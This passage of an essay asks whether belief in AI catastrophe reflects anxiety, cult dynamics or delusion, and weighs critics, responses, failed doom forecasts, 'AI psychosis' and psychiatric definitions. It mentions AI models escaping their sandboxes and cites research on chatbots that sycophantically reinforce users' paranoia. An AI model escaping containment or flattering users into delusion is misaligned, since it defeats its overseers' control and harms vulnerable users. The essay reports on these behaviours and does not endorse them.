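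By December 2026 the situation no longer feels as it did in June 2025. Another commenter had planned to lower their confidence that current methods would lead to superintelligence from about 80% to 70% if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. AI has since produced major results in mathematics, which removes that reason for doubt. Models have also escaped from their sandboxes. Unless progress reverses, the condition for Valentine's pause will probably not be met, at least if "the situation" means what AI can do.

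These developments count against the strongest version of the Shepard tone comparison, in which alarm keeps rising while the underlying situation stays the same. The forecasts have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's estimate had lengthened by about a year in the year before Valentine's post, which he described as a psychological relief. In November 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. People who respond to news would revise their forecasts this way, but so might anxious people who follow the news.

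But Valentine never denied that AI was advancing, and he also expected the situation to look increasingly dire. Both sides would have predicted more alarm by late 2026, and people did react to Coxon's posts with more alarm. More capable AI makes the first premise of the argument for AI risk more probable. That doesn't settle whether people can control such systems, or whether Ruth reads about them every night because she was an unhappy child.

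In the discussion, Valentine conceded that his test was much messier than he had hoped. He wanted to know what people would observe if distress lay behind the focus on doom, and he agreed that waiting for forecasts to fail was a slow and noisy way to find out. Two readers suggested better tests that don't require waiting until 2028.

The first proposal was to measure how people feel, using a standard mood questionnaire or smartwatch heart-rate data. Researchers could see whether people feel worse after they become convinced of the risk, and whether believers who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe. Valentine liked this and offered to help with a study, but didn't think he could run one himself. Such a study could show whether mood sustains the belief, which his own test could not.

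The other reader suggested looking at what people choose to talk about. In this reader's view, guessing the date of superintelligence is more exciting than it is useful for reducing the risk, while studying the inner workings of models is useful but rather dry. A community driven by emotion rather than strategy should therefore spend too much time on dates. The reader's impression was that AI safety includes people driven by each, and that those driven by emotion are probably the majority. This is only an impression, and it depends on a view about which work is useful that people in the field dispute. But the reader takes the risk seriously, and if the impression is accurate, Valentine could be right about most of the people involved and wrong about the rest.

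## The comparison with cults

Valentine's theory was about frightened people who keep one another frightened. Critics who call AI safety a cult make the stronger claim that the group recruits people, holds on to them and stops them thinking clearly. They often add a separate and better argument, that people have predicted the end of the world many times before and been wrong.

### What scholars mean by "cult"

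Sociologists of religion once used "cult" as a neutral term for a small, loosely organised group with new beliefs, as opposed to a sect, which has broken away from an established religion. After more than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, most of the public heard the word as an accusation. In 1993 the sociologist James Richardson argued that scholars should stop using the word, and many now write about "new religious movements" instead.

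Their main objection is that the word "cult" assumes a group is harmful and its members can no longer think for themselves, when research ought to find out whether either is true. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, studied the Unification Church, or "Moonies", whom newspapers had accused of brainwashing. In 1984 she reported that about nine in ten of the people who attended its residential workshops never joined, and that most of those who did join left within a few years.

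Other researchers keep the word for groups that do harm. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wanted it to mean a group with a leader whom members come to worship, a programme of coercive persuasion, and exploitation of ordinary members by those at the top. In everyday use, people usually have some mixture of these features in mind:

- a leader whom nobody in the group may criticise
- isolation from family and outsiders
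- control over members' time, money or relationships
- a date for the end of the world
- punishment for anyone who leaves

These features bear mainly on testimony, because people who can't safely disagree are not independent witnesses.

### Andreessen and Chollet

The best-known version of the charge appears in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, June 2023). Andreessen divides people who call for limits on AI into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who would profit from regulation. The names come from American Prohibition, which both groups welcomed. He writes that attacking their motives isn't enough, and he offers two arguments on the merits. The first is that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and will no more decide to kill us than a toaster will. The second is that the warnings are unscientific, because believers can't say what would falsify them.

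He then questions the Baptists' motives, which he says he would not normally do. He suggests that some of them exaggerate the danger of their work to show how important it is, and that some are paid to worry. He also says that "AI risk" has become a cult that has drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors as well as fringe characters.

His evidence is mostly Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, with his own comments added in square brackets. Millenarians believe in a coming transformation of society that will change everything, and he adds "the arrival of AI". They think only dramatic events can change the world, and he adds bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres. They also expect a reward in the purified world to come, but here he can offer only their being "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

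The comparison is strained when it comes to millenarianism. According to a Social Science Research Council account that draws on an Oxford handbook, the term usually refers to the cataclysmic arrival of a *utopian* era. In the argument for AI risk, the catastrophe kills everyone, including believers, and no utopia follows. Some believers also expect AI to bring paradise if it goes well, and the definition fits them better.

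The comparison with cults fits AI enthusiasts at least as well. Andreessen himself calls the development of AI a moral obligation, and he thinks replacing all human labour would lead to "a material utopia". Robert Geraci, who wrote the 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, began with people who looked forward to AI, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told TribLive that their language reminded him of early Christianity, with laws of science in place of God.

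François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, described "AI doomers" and "singularitarians" as similar "eschatological cults", according to The Decoder. (Eschatology is doctrine about the end of the world.) Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform life for the better. Chollet sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years, and from others who had stopped because they expected AI to make saving unnecessary.

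Chollet's evidence is about behaviour, but whether it is foolish to stop saving depends on the probability of doom. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% has lost about a fifth of the reason to save, which is a poor reason to stop. At 95%, nearly all of the reason is gone, so Chollet can fault a person who believes that figure only by showing that it is much too high. He did argue that existing AI systems lacked intelligence and generality, but that argument was stronger when he made it than it is now.

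The literary scholar Alan Jacobs replied to Andreessen in marginal notes on his essay. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question. He also noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treats it as only code when describing its dangers. Jacobs is a little unfair in claiming that Andreessen only called people names. Andreessen makes his arguments about toasters and falsifiability before the passage on cults, though that passage adds nothing to either argument.

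Andreessen also wants readers to take into account that safety researchers are paid. Readers should take his financial interests into account too, since his own firm had invested heavily in AI start-ups. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* lists several of them.

### Cegłowski's outside argument

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a more careful case in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk about "the idea that eats smart people" that he published on his website. He begins with eleven objections to the argument for AI risk. In one, he argues that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, since Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. He then asks what listeners should do if they still find the argument persuasive.

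He imagines strangers in funny robes who come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. The householder questions them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their case. She has taken the inside view, which judges an argument by its content. The outside view considers its form and context. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all her experience indicates that they belong to a cult.

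Cegłowski has reason to be wary of his own judgement, because AI scenarios give him a feeling he remembers from his twenties. He used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracy theories, and would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

His outside argument can be written out like this:

1. A clever speaker can convince me of a strange claim whether or not it is true.
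2. So my failure to refute a clever case for a strange claim is only weak evidence for it.
3. I should therefore also consider what the belief does to people who hold it.
4. Belief in AI risk makes people grandiose, hungry for power and careless of ordinary problems.
5. A belief that does this to people deserves distrust.
6. So I may distrust the case for AI risk even if I can't refute it.

Most of the second half of the talk supports the fourth premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* was Cegłowski's main target, counted the happiness of astronomical numbers of future people among the stakes. Malaria and war look small by comparison, and Cegłowski points out that multiplying such numbers by tiny probabilities can justify almost anything. He remembers a similar excuse for shortages under communism, that the system was busy fixing the world.

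He also thinks that believers start to imitate the machine they fear. If a superintelligence might take over the world, clever people may feel entitled to take it over first. He compares them to nine-year-olds camping in the back garden, who shine torches on the side of the tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster.

The first two premises are persuasive, and some invented figures show how much they should lower a listener's confidence. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 strange claims are true, and that a listener finds no flaw in the arguments for 90 of the true claims and 2,970 (30%) of the false ones. Of the 3,060 claims that convince her, only 90, or about 3%, are true. If groups with robes and compounds hold 20% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, learning that such a group holds a claim that convinced her should lower her estimate of the probability that it is true to 1%.

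The fifth premise is the weak one, because "distrust" could mean keeping believers away from power or doubting that their belief is true. If a belief makes people behave badly, that is a reason to keep them away from power, which seems to be what Cegłowski cares about most. It is evidence that the belief is false only if false beliefs corrupt people more than true ones do. Governments were right to believe that physicists could build an atomic bomb, for example, and that belief did not make them modest.

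Cegłowski opens the talk with the question of whether the first atomic test, in 1945, would set the atmosphere on fire. The fear was as grandiose as any, and physicists settled it with a calculation. He says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas he compares our understanding of minds to alchemy. But ignorance about minds also makes it harder to be confident that a superintelligence would be safe.

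### MIRI's reply to Cegłowski

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI accepts that an idea's crankish appearance is some evidence against it, but argues that the arguments screen off this evidence, so a listener who has heard them no longer needs to give much weight to how the speaker first looked. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost.

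The reply's main objection is that the outside view can be used just as easily to dismiss unusual beliefs that are true. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a listener could have dismissed him because almost nobody ever does. The reply also compares religion with medicine. Both promise to heal the sick, so people have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart.

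Borlaug and the Wrights are easy to pick out in hindsight. Someone who ignored everyone who claimed they were about to save a billion lives would be right nearly every time. MIRI answers that missing every "first" is acceptable when experiments are easy to run, but could be fatal when they aren't. That risk is a good reason to look into a strange claim, though not to believe it.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one. MIRI assumes she can, and Cegłowski assumes she often can't. If the listener in the example were fooled by only 1% of false claims instead of 30%, about 48% of the claims that convinced her would be true. If Cegłowski is right about her, she has good reason to ignore a confident believer. But even her final estimate of 1%, which is based on invented figures, might be too high to dismiss when the claim is about human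 extinction.

### How well the features fit

Yudkowsky is the nearest thing AI safety has to a cult leader, and Duncan titles part of his history "Yudkowsky's Apostles". But his supposed followers criticise him in public. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk write, criticised his forecasting record in detail. When Valentine told LessWrong readers that their fear was an addiction, they argued with him in the comments.

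Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, comes close to making the cult charge itself. It argues that predictions of AI doom resemble Christian prophecies of the apocalypse, which its author considers untrustworthy, and that the movement should therefore put climate change before AI alignment. Outside the forum, a reviewer in The Argument accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but complained in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that they leave other premises undefended.

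The evidence on isolation and control is more mixed. Duncan describes a subculture whose marriages and feuds extend across the organisations that now ask for the public's trust, and whose psychological workshops some former participants call coercive. Even if nobody intends to control anyone, a person whose employer, friends and partner all share a belief would find that belief hard to give up.

The community also has its own rituals. In December 2025 nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, a ceremony with readings and a 28-person choir, during which the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, who has described his role as that of a "village priest", told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The ceremony is religious in style, but groups that are not cults also hold ceremonies and sing together, for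 example at state funerals and football matches.

Many people who believe in AI risk are outside the community that critics compare to a cult. In 2017 MIRI named Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Bart Selman at Cornell and Hinton at Toronto among the respectable researchers who took the problem seriously. Andreessen would say that the cult has drawn in experts too. For that to be literally true, he would have to show how a group controls professors who don't live with it or depend on it for a job. Surveys of researchers are a better guide than a few names to how common the belief is outside the community.

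People in the field give probabilities of catastrophe and disagree about them, although the scenario *AI 2027* looks like it sets a date for the apocalypse. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates are for different events, but the two don't seem to be repeating a shared doctrine. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris hides the warning among dry qualifications, which prophets don't usually do.

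A single probability forecast is hard to refute, but evidence can build up against a series of them. If someone forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe every year for ten years, and the forecasts were sound, the chance of ten years without one would be about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power).

Many people also expect doomsday groups to believe more firmly after the predicted date passes. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucer. They reported that members started looking for converts after neither came. In 2025 Thomas Kelly found from newly opened archives that the group had sought converts before the date and soon fell apart after it, and that the researchers had interfered with events. The book is therefore poor evidence of what believers in AI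 risk would do after a failed forecast.

As for punishment, Valentine mostly left the rationalists in 2018 and still publishes on their main forum. (When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, it was the company that wanted his silence.)

### The Zizians

A small group that formed around the rationalists fits the popular idea of a cult much better. Reporters call its members Zizians after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the group's apparent leader. According to CBS News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*, they were young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI.

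Reporters link the group to six deaths, including those of two members. In 2022 a member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and later that year someone killed the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko. In January 2025 the landlord was killed, and three days later a US border agent and a member of the group died in a shoot-out in Vermont, according to the Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026).

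In February 2026, seven Zizians were in jail in three states awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). Prosecutors have since charged Zajko with killing her parents, PBS News reports. LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

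The group had turned against the rationalist organisations years earlier. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and several others outside a retreat centre in northern California where CFAR, which Valentine co-founded, was holding an event. They had put on masks, blocked the exits and handed out fliers attacking CFAR. Associated Press' *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* reports that they said they were protesting against sexual misconduct among the rationalists.

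Rationalists can't settle the matter just by pointing to this split, since new sects often begin with one. A community that encourages clever young people to follow strange arguments wherever they lead, and tells them that the fate of the world is at stake, may attract unstable people or make their instability worse. That is a serious reason for its organisers to look after members better. But the seven people in jail are few compared with the nearly 500 who attended a single Solstice.

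### Failed predictions of doom

The track-record argument is that people have often predicted catastrophe, nearly all of their predictions have failed, and the latest one will therefore probably fail too. This argument doesn't depend on how believers live, so it would be just as strong if none of them had belonged to a cult.

One striking failed prediction appeared in *Science* in 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that they had fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates. On such a curve, the population's doubling time is roughly half the time left before the final date, so it was about 33 years in 1960 and should have been about five in 2016.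 The formula worked well for thirty years, until the 1990s.

Others combine this argument with the cult charge. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes of a "millenarian death cult" in *The Doom Franchise* (2026), but most of the essay is about forecasting. He compares warnings about AI with Ehrlich's predictions of famine and with World3, the computer simulation behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. He thinks charts and simulations give such forecasts an "illusory objectivity", because anything that grows exponentially soon looks alarming.

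Ehrlich's prediction plainly failed, but some of the other past predictions the Issues & Insights editorial lists are weaker examples than they look. It quotes Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless we stopped using fossil fuels within five years. That is a deadline for action, so humanity's survival in 2023 doesn't refute it. President Carter said in 1977 that the world *could* use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. American reserves have grown by 28% since then, which mostly shows that "proven" reserves are not a fixed stock.

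A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can help estimate how much such failures should lower a p(doom). It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then divides the first by the second. If 100 warnings have all failed, the next has a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, and it is far below Hubinger's figure.

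The base rate depends on which warnings are counted. Recht likens talk of AI doom to climate activism, while *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* groups AI with religious prophecy and separates both from climate change. Someone else might compare AI to the arrival of a more powerful society among weaker ones, which has often ended badly for the weaker. Nobody has a neutral way to choose, so the base rate is a starting point that evidence about AI can change.

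Collections of failed warnings are also selective. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, which documents old panics about new technology. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Some predictions of harm turn out wrong because people act on them. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain chemicals would destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out.

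The survivorship objection is that survivors will always find that every prediction of human extinction has failed, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. If 1,000 planets each faced ten such warnings, and each warning had a 10% chance of being right, about 350 planets would survive, and their historians would all report ten false alarms. If each warning had only a 0.1% chance of being right, about 990 planets would survive, and their historians would report the same thing.

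This weakens the record as evidence, but perhaps not completely. Survival is nearly three times as common on the safer planets, and philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own existence as evidence that they live on one. The objection also doesn't apply to the predictions about famine or oil. A famine that killed 100 million people a year would have left billions of witnesses, so Ehrlich's failed prediction is ordinary evidence that experts can be badly wrong about disasters.

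Recht also makes a point that fits poorly with the comparison to Ehrlich. He grants that believers in AI risk have got a number of things right, but says this is because they take their forecasts from the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. He calls the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". No one was spending comparable sums to bring about the infinite population forecast in 1960. If Recht is right, the first premise of the argument for AI risk, that developers will build such systems, is more likely to be true than a trend line alone would suggest.

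## Delusion, paranoia and "psychosis" as labels for a disputed belief

Critics use "cult" to describe a group, but to describe one believer's state of mind they often borrow terms from psychiatry, usually "delusion", "paranoia" and, more recently, "AI psychosis". Clinicians use these terms for particular conditions, so we can check how well they fit belief in AI risk.

### Hamiel's "psychosis factory"

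A week after Coxon resigned, the technology blogger Nathan Hamiel called his claim "absolutely preposterous" and wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Hamiel suggests mostly the same causes for the belief as other critics do, such as films about murderous robots, the rewards of alarming an audience and the companies' wish to look powerful. He adds that believers hear mostly from one another. These are ordinary influences on healthy people, and none is a symptom of psychosis.

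The essay also makes a number of arguments about AI that don't depend on its impolite title. Like Marcus, Hamiel wants believers to explain how the extinction would happen. He expects them to answer that a superintelligence would "figure it out", which he calls "magic, not technology". He also discusses the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them, and finds it absurd to suppose that nobody would notice the factory running out of control. He answers the suggestion that AI could talk people into destroying themselves by saying that people can easily manipulate AI too.

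His demand for details is fair, but believers can answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. This answer works only if the gap in ability would be that large and intelligence matters as much in the world as it does in chess. His reply about manipulation is weaker, because con men sometimes fall for other people's cons.

He also cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, whose researchers could not show that AI would definitely threaten human extinction but "could not rule out the possibility". Hamiel objects that nobody ever rules out destruction, and that believers seize on "incredibly minuscule probabilities". He is right that failing to rule something out is very weak evidence for it. But it is no evidence that the probability is minuscule, so he needs another reason for that claim.

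He also complains about a graph from the research group AI Impacts that combines extinction with disempowerment. He writes that if disempowerment counts, his own p(doom) is "certainly higher than 0", but he doesn't give a figure. If he means a few per cent, and the disempowerment is permanent, he holds a mild form of AI risk belief himself.

### How "AI psychosis" changed its meaning

The phrase "AI psychosis" first became common as a name for delusional thinking that develops or worsens during heavy use of a chatbot. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, partly because its training rewarded answers that people liked. The user becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot adapts its next answer to the conversation so far. The title compares this to a *folie à deux*,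 in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

Researchers simulated 300 conversations between two copies of an OpenAI model, one of which played a user worried about an incident at work, with varying levels of paranoia. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. Both sides were software, so the simulation can't show how people would react, but two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in patients at British clinics.

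Cases serious enough to appear in medical records seem to be rare. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers judged that a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them, or about one in 7,700. It had amplified distorted ideas that 18 of the 28 already had, and only three had no symptoms before the chatbot set them off. Lee notes that the true number may be higher, because the records show chatbot use only if somebody asked about it.

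"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use it only as a "descriptive and heuristic label". Labels like that drift easily. In January 2026 a blogger complained in Oblomovka's *AI Psychosis, AI Apotheosis* (2026) that new terms with narrow definitions get fuzzier as more people adopt them, and this one was soon in use for several quite different states:

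- Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in March that he was in a "state of psychosis" from trying to find out what AI agents could do, according to Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*. He meant that he was excited and afraid of falling behind.
- *Your CEO is suffering from AI psychosis* turned the phrase on sleepless executives and developers who can't stop using AI agents.
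- In October the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem*, applied it to Anthropic because the company believes, or says it believes, that its models deserve moral consideration.

Hamiel added people who expect AI to kill everyone. The phrase can now refer to someone who is too excited about AI, too frightened of it, or too kind to it. These people have little in common except that a critic (or, in Karpathy's case, the person himself) thinks AI has affected their judgment.

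The older meaning is still current. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026), published in the same month as Hamiel's essay, used the phrase for psychological harm caused by AI. A reader who knows it from there could easily think that Coxon had become ill. To show that he had AI psychosis in this sense, a critic would need evidence that long conversations with a chatbot had caused or strengthened a delusion, and working for a company that makes chatbots is not evidence of that.

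### A list of disorders

The LessWrong post *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* argues that people who see AI as a malevolent force waiting to betray humanity closely mirror patients with paranoid personality disorder or persecutory delusions. According to the post, those who attribute godlike powers to AI show thinking often associated with paranoid schizophrenia or schizotypal personality disorder, which involves odd beliefs and discomfort with other people. The post also argues that those who see themselves as prophets show the grandiosity of bipolar mania.

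The author accepts that some fears about AI are rational and that people without any disorder can be pessimists. But the post describes no patients and cites no study of believers. The author infers a disorder from the content of a belief because similar beliefs occur in people with that disorder. Someone reasoning this way could find illness almost anywhere. For example, an accountant whose job is to look for fraud may think, as a paranoid patient might, that someone is secretly working against the company.

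The resemblance is also weaker than it looks, because the post is mainly about people who think that AI hates us or that doom is certain, and the argument for AI risk requires neither belief. Its author recommends learning about AI and limiting the time spent on worry, which is sensible advice for an anxious reader whether or not AI is dangerous. Diagnosing people who fear extinction doesn't answer one reply to the post, whose writer was not an "AI doomer" but thought AI could still do great damage, for instance by disrupting American politics until nobody protected international trade.

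### What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) describes delusion in two ways that don't quite agree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes both. The glossary defines a delusion as a "false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that someone firmly holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and what almost everyone else believes. The chapter on psychotic disorders omits the word "false" and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators, quotes the second description from the current edition, DSM-5-TR.

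The glossary makes an exception for beliefs that other members of a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. DSM-5's definition of a mental disorder also excludes socially deviant behaviour, whether political, religious or sexual, unless it results from a dysfunction in the individual, so shocking opinions alone do not make someone mentally ill.

Belief in AI risk fits these descriptions badly in most of the people who have made it famous, partly because they are not certain. Leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Karl Jaspers, the psychiatrist and philosopher whose 1913 work still shapes the definition of delusion, thought that a patient with persecutory delusions *knows* he is persecuted rather than merely believing it, as *Paranoid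 atmospheres* explains.

Many people who worry about AI risk also revise their estimates. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and then earlier as AI progressed. A critic could fairly object that he changed the date but still predicts catastrophe, as failed prophets do. The better test is whether any evidence would lower a believer's p(doom), their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. The belief may be fixed if they can't think of any such evidence, but it isn't if they would, for example, halve their estimate once researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably.

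They are also not alone in the belief. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing it doesn't commit anyone to a particular p(doom), but the letter shows that serious concern is common where these people work, so the exception for subcultures would probably cover them.

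That exception is the weakest part of the defence. If Hamiel is right that believers hear only from other believers, the exception spares them the diagnosis just because there are enough of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions critics who see no good reason to excuse a belief because it is shared, and who point out that the exception rules out group delusions by definition. A critic of the AI labs could adopt these critics' view, but couldn't then rely on the DSM's wording, because they would be arguing against it.

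The psychiatric term "overvalued idea" might suit a minority of believers better. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* describes it as a rigid, preoccupying belief that a person defends and builds on, and that others in their culture or subculture share. A believer who talks only about AI and dismisses every objection as stupid may well have one, but so may many sceptics, football supporters and members of political parties.

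A clinical delusion about AI tends to differ from the argument for AI risk. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* mentions patients who had the impression that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts or choosing content to harass them. In persecutory delusions the danger is typically aimed at the patient, whereas the danger in the argument for AI risk is aimed at nobody in particular and doesn't depend on the machine having any information about humans.

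Ivan and Priya, two invented people, both say that AI is going to kill them. Ivan is certain because he sees messages to him in the adverts on his phone, and when his sister can't see them, he concludes that the AI has recruited her. Priya put the chance of human extinction at 20% after reading about models that escaped from their sandboxes, then cut it to 15% when a colleague explained how easy the escapes would have been to prevent. Ivan should see a doctor. Priya may be wrong, perhaps badly, but *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* notes that forming a belief at odds with the evidence is "nothing unusual" in healthy people.

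### True delusions and false diagnoses

Jaspers thought it "superficial and wrong" to define a delusion as a false belief that nobody can correct. His objection is clearest in the case of a jealous husband who decides that his wife is unfaithful because the neighbours have bought yellow curtains. No argument can shake him. Unknown to him, she is having an affair with a colleague. His belief is true, but he would have reached it even if she were faithful, and he still needs help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) accordingly treats resistance to counterevidence as what makes such a belief a delusion, and accepts that some delusions are true.

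The opposite mistake is to call a sound belief a delusion. Martha Mitchell's husband, John, ran President Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign. Soon after the Watergate burglary, she said that a campaign security man had kept her in a California hotel room and pulled the telephone from the wall, and that she had been held down and sedated. Nixon's aides spread the story that she was a drinker and unstable. In 1975 James McCord, one of the burglars, confirmed her account. The psychologist Brendan Maher later used the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases in which a clinician mistakes a true but unlikely report for a delusion.

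It can be very hard to tell which of these two things has happened. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* (Parsapoor and Sayyah, 2026) describes a 42-year-old woman who was convinced that her husband was unfaithful. Over six years, several psychiatrists treated her for delusional jealousy, first with three antipsychotic drugs and then with electroconvulsive therapy. After the first session of electroconvulsive therapy, her husband told the psychiatrist that he had a long-standing lover and a secret second wife. "She was right all along," he said, and demanded that nobody tell her.

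Parsapoor and Sayyah condemn the secrecy but think several features still supported the diagnosis, because she had been certain from small clues such as unexplained expenses and changes of routine. A secret second marriage would leave just those clues. But she had already been convinced for four years when treatment began, and six years later the husband confessed to a relationship of "over 5 years". If it had not lasted much longer than that, and there had been no earlier one, her belief was false when she formed it and became true later.

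Even a correct diagnosis of Ivan would therefore not settle whether superintelligence is dangerous, and a later catastrophe would not show that he had been well.

### The Goldwater Rule

Psychiatrists have their own reasons for not diagnosing people in the news. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not. Some called him paranoid, and some compared him to Hitler. The magazine put the number 1,189 on its cover, though it was less than a tenth of those asked and slightly less than half of those who replied. Goldwater lost the election, sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

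The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1973 with the Goldwater Rule. The rule allows members to discuss psychiatric matters in general, but makes it unethical to give a professional opinion on a public figure without having examined the person and been authorised to speak. A diagnosis made from television is likely to be wrong, it can harm the person, and it may put real patients off seeing a psychiatrist. It also lets a doctor's political opinion pass for a medical one. Many of the replies to *Fact* read like objections to Goldwater's policy on nuclear weapons.

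Some psychiatrists have criticized the rule, especially since Donald Trump became president. They argue that years of speeches and interviews can reveal more than an hour in a consulting room, and that a doctor who sees a danger to the public has a duty to say so. That argument is reasonable for someone with a vast public record and control of nuclear weapons, but it is harder to make about a 27-year-old researcher whom most people know from one series of posts.

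The rule doesn't bind LeCun or Hamiel, who are not psychiatrists, and few readers would take "psychosis factory" for a medical finding. But most of the reasons behind the rule apply to anyone who uses "psychosis" literally, and equally to a psychiatrist who declares Coxon sane from a distance.

### "Sluggish schizophrenia"

Defenders of unpopular beliefs sometimes compare such labels to the abuse of psychiatry in the Soviet Union. The Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his school defined schizophrenia broadly, with a "sluggish" form that progressed so slowly that a person who seemed almost normal could still be diagnosed with it. Its supposed signs included stubbornness, conflict with authority and "reformist delusions", meaning a conviction that society needed to change.

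The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya protested in Red Square in August 1968 against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The authorities arrested her the following year. Psychiatrists diagnosed her with sluggish schizophrenia, and she spent time in a special psychiatric hospital in Kazan before her release in 1972. General Pyotr Grigorenko, who had defended the Crimean Tatars, spent years in such hospitals with a diagnosis that also mentioned reformist ideas. American psychiatrists examined him at his request in 1979 and found no mental illness.

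Some of the Soviet doctors were cynical, but the American psychiatrist Walter Reich, who interviewed several of them, thought that others believed their diagnoses. Open dissent was so dangerous and rare that a person who risked it could look mad to them. This is a good argument for excluding political deviance from the definition of a disorder, since almost nobody around Gorbanevskaya would have said aloud that they agreed with her.

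The post about paranoia and the Soviet diagnosis both treat the content of an opinion as a symptom, but the comparison is otherwise badly out of proportion. Soviet doctors had the power of the state behind them, and their diagnoses led to locked wards and forced injections, whereas a blogger's insult leads to an online argument in which the target can answer back. Coxon answered his critics on national television, and several of the people accused of delusion run or advise some of the richest companies in the world. The comparison would be apt if, for example, an AI company could commit an employee to hospital for a high p(doom).

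### Testimonial injustice

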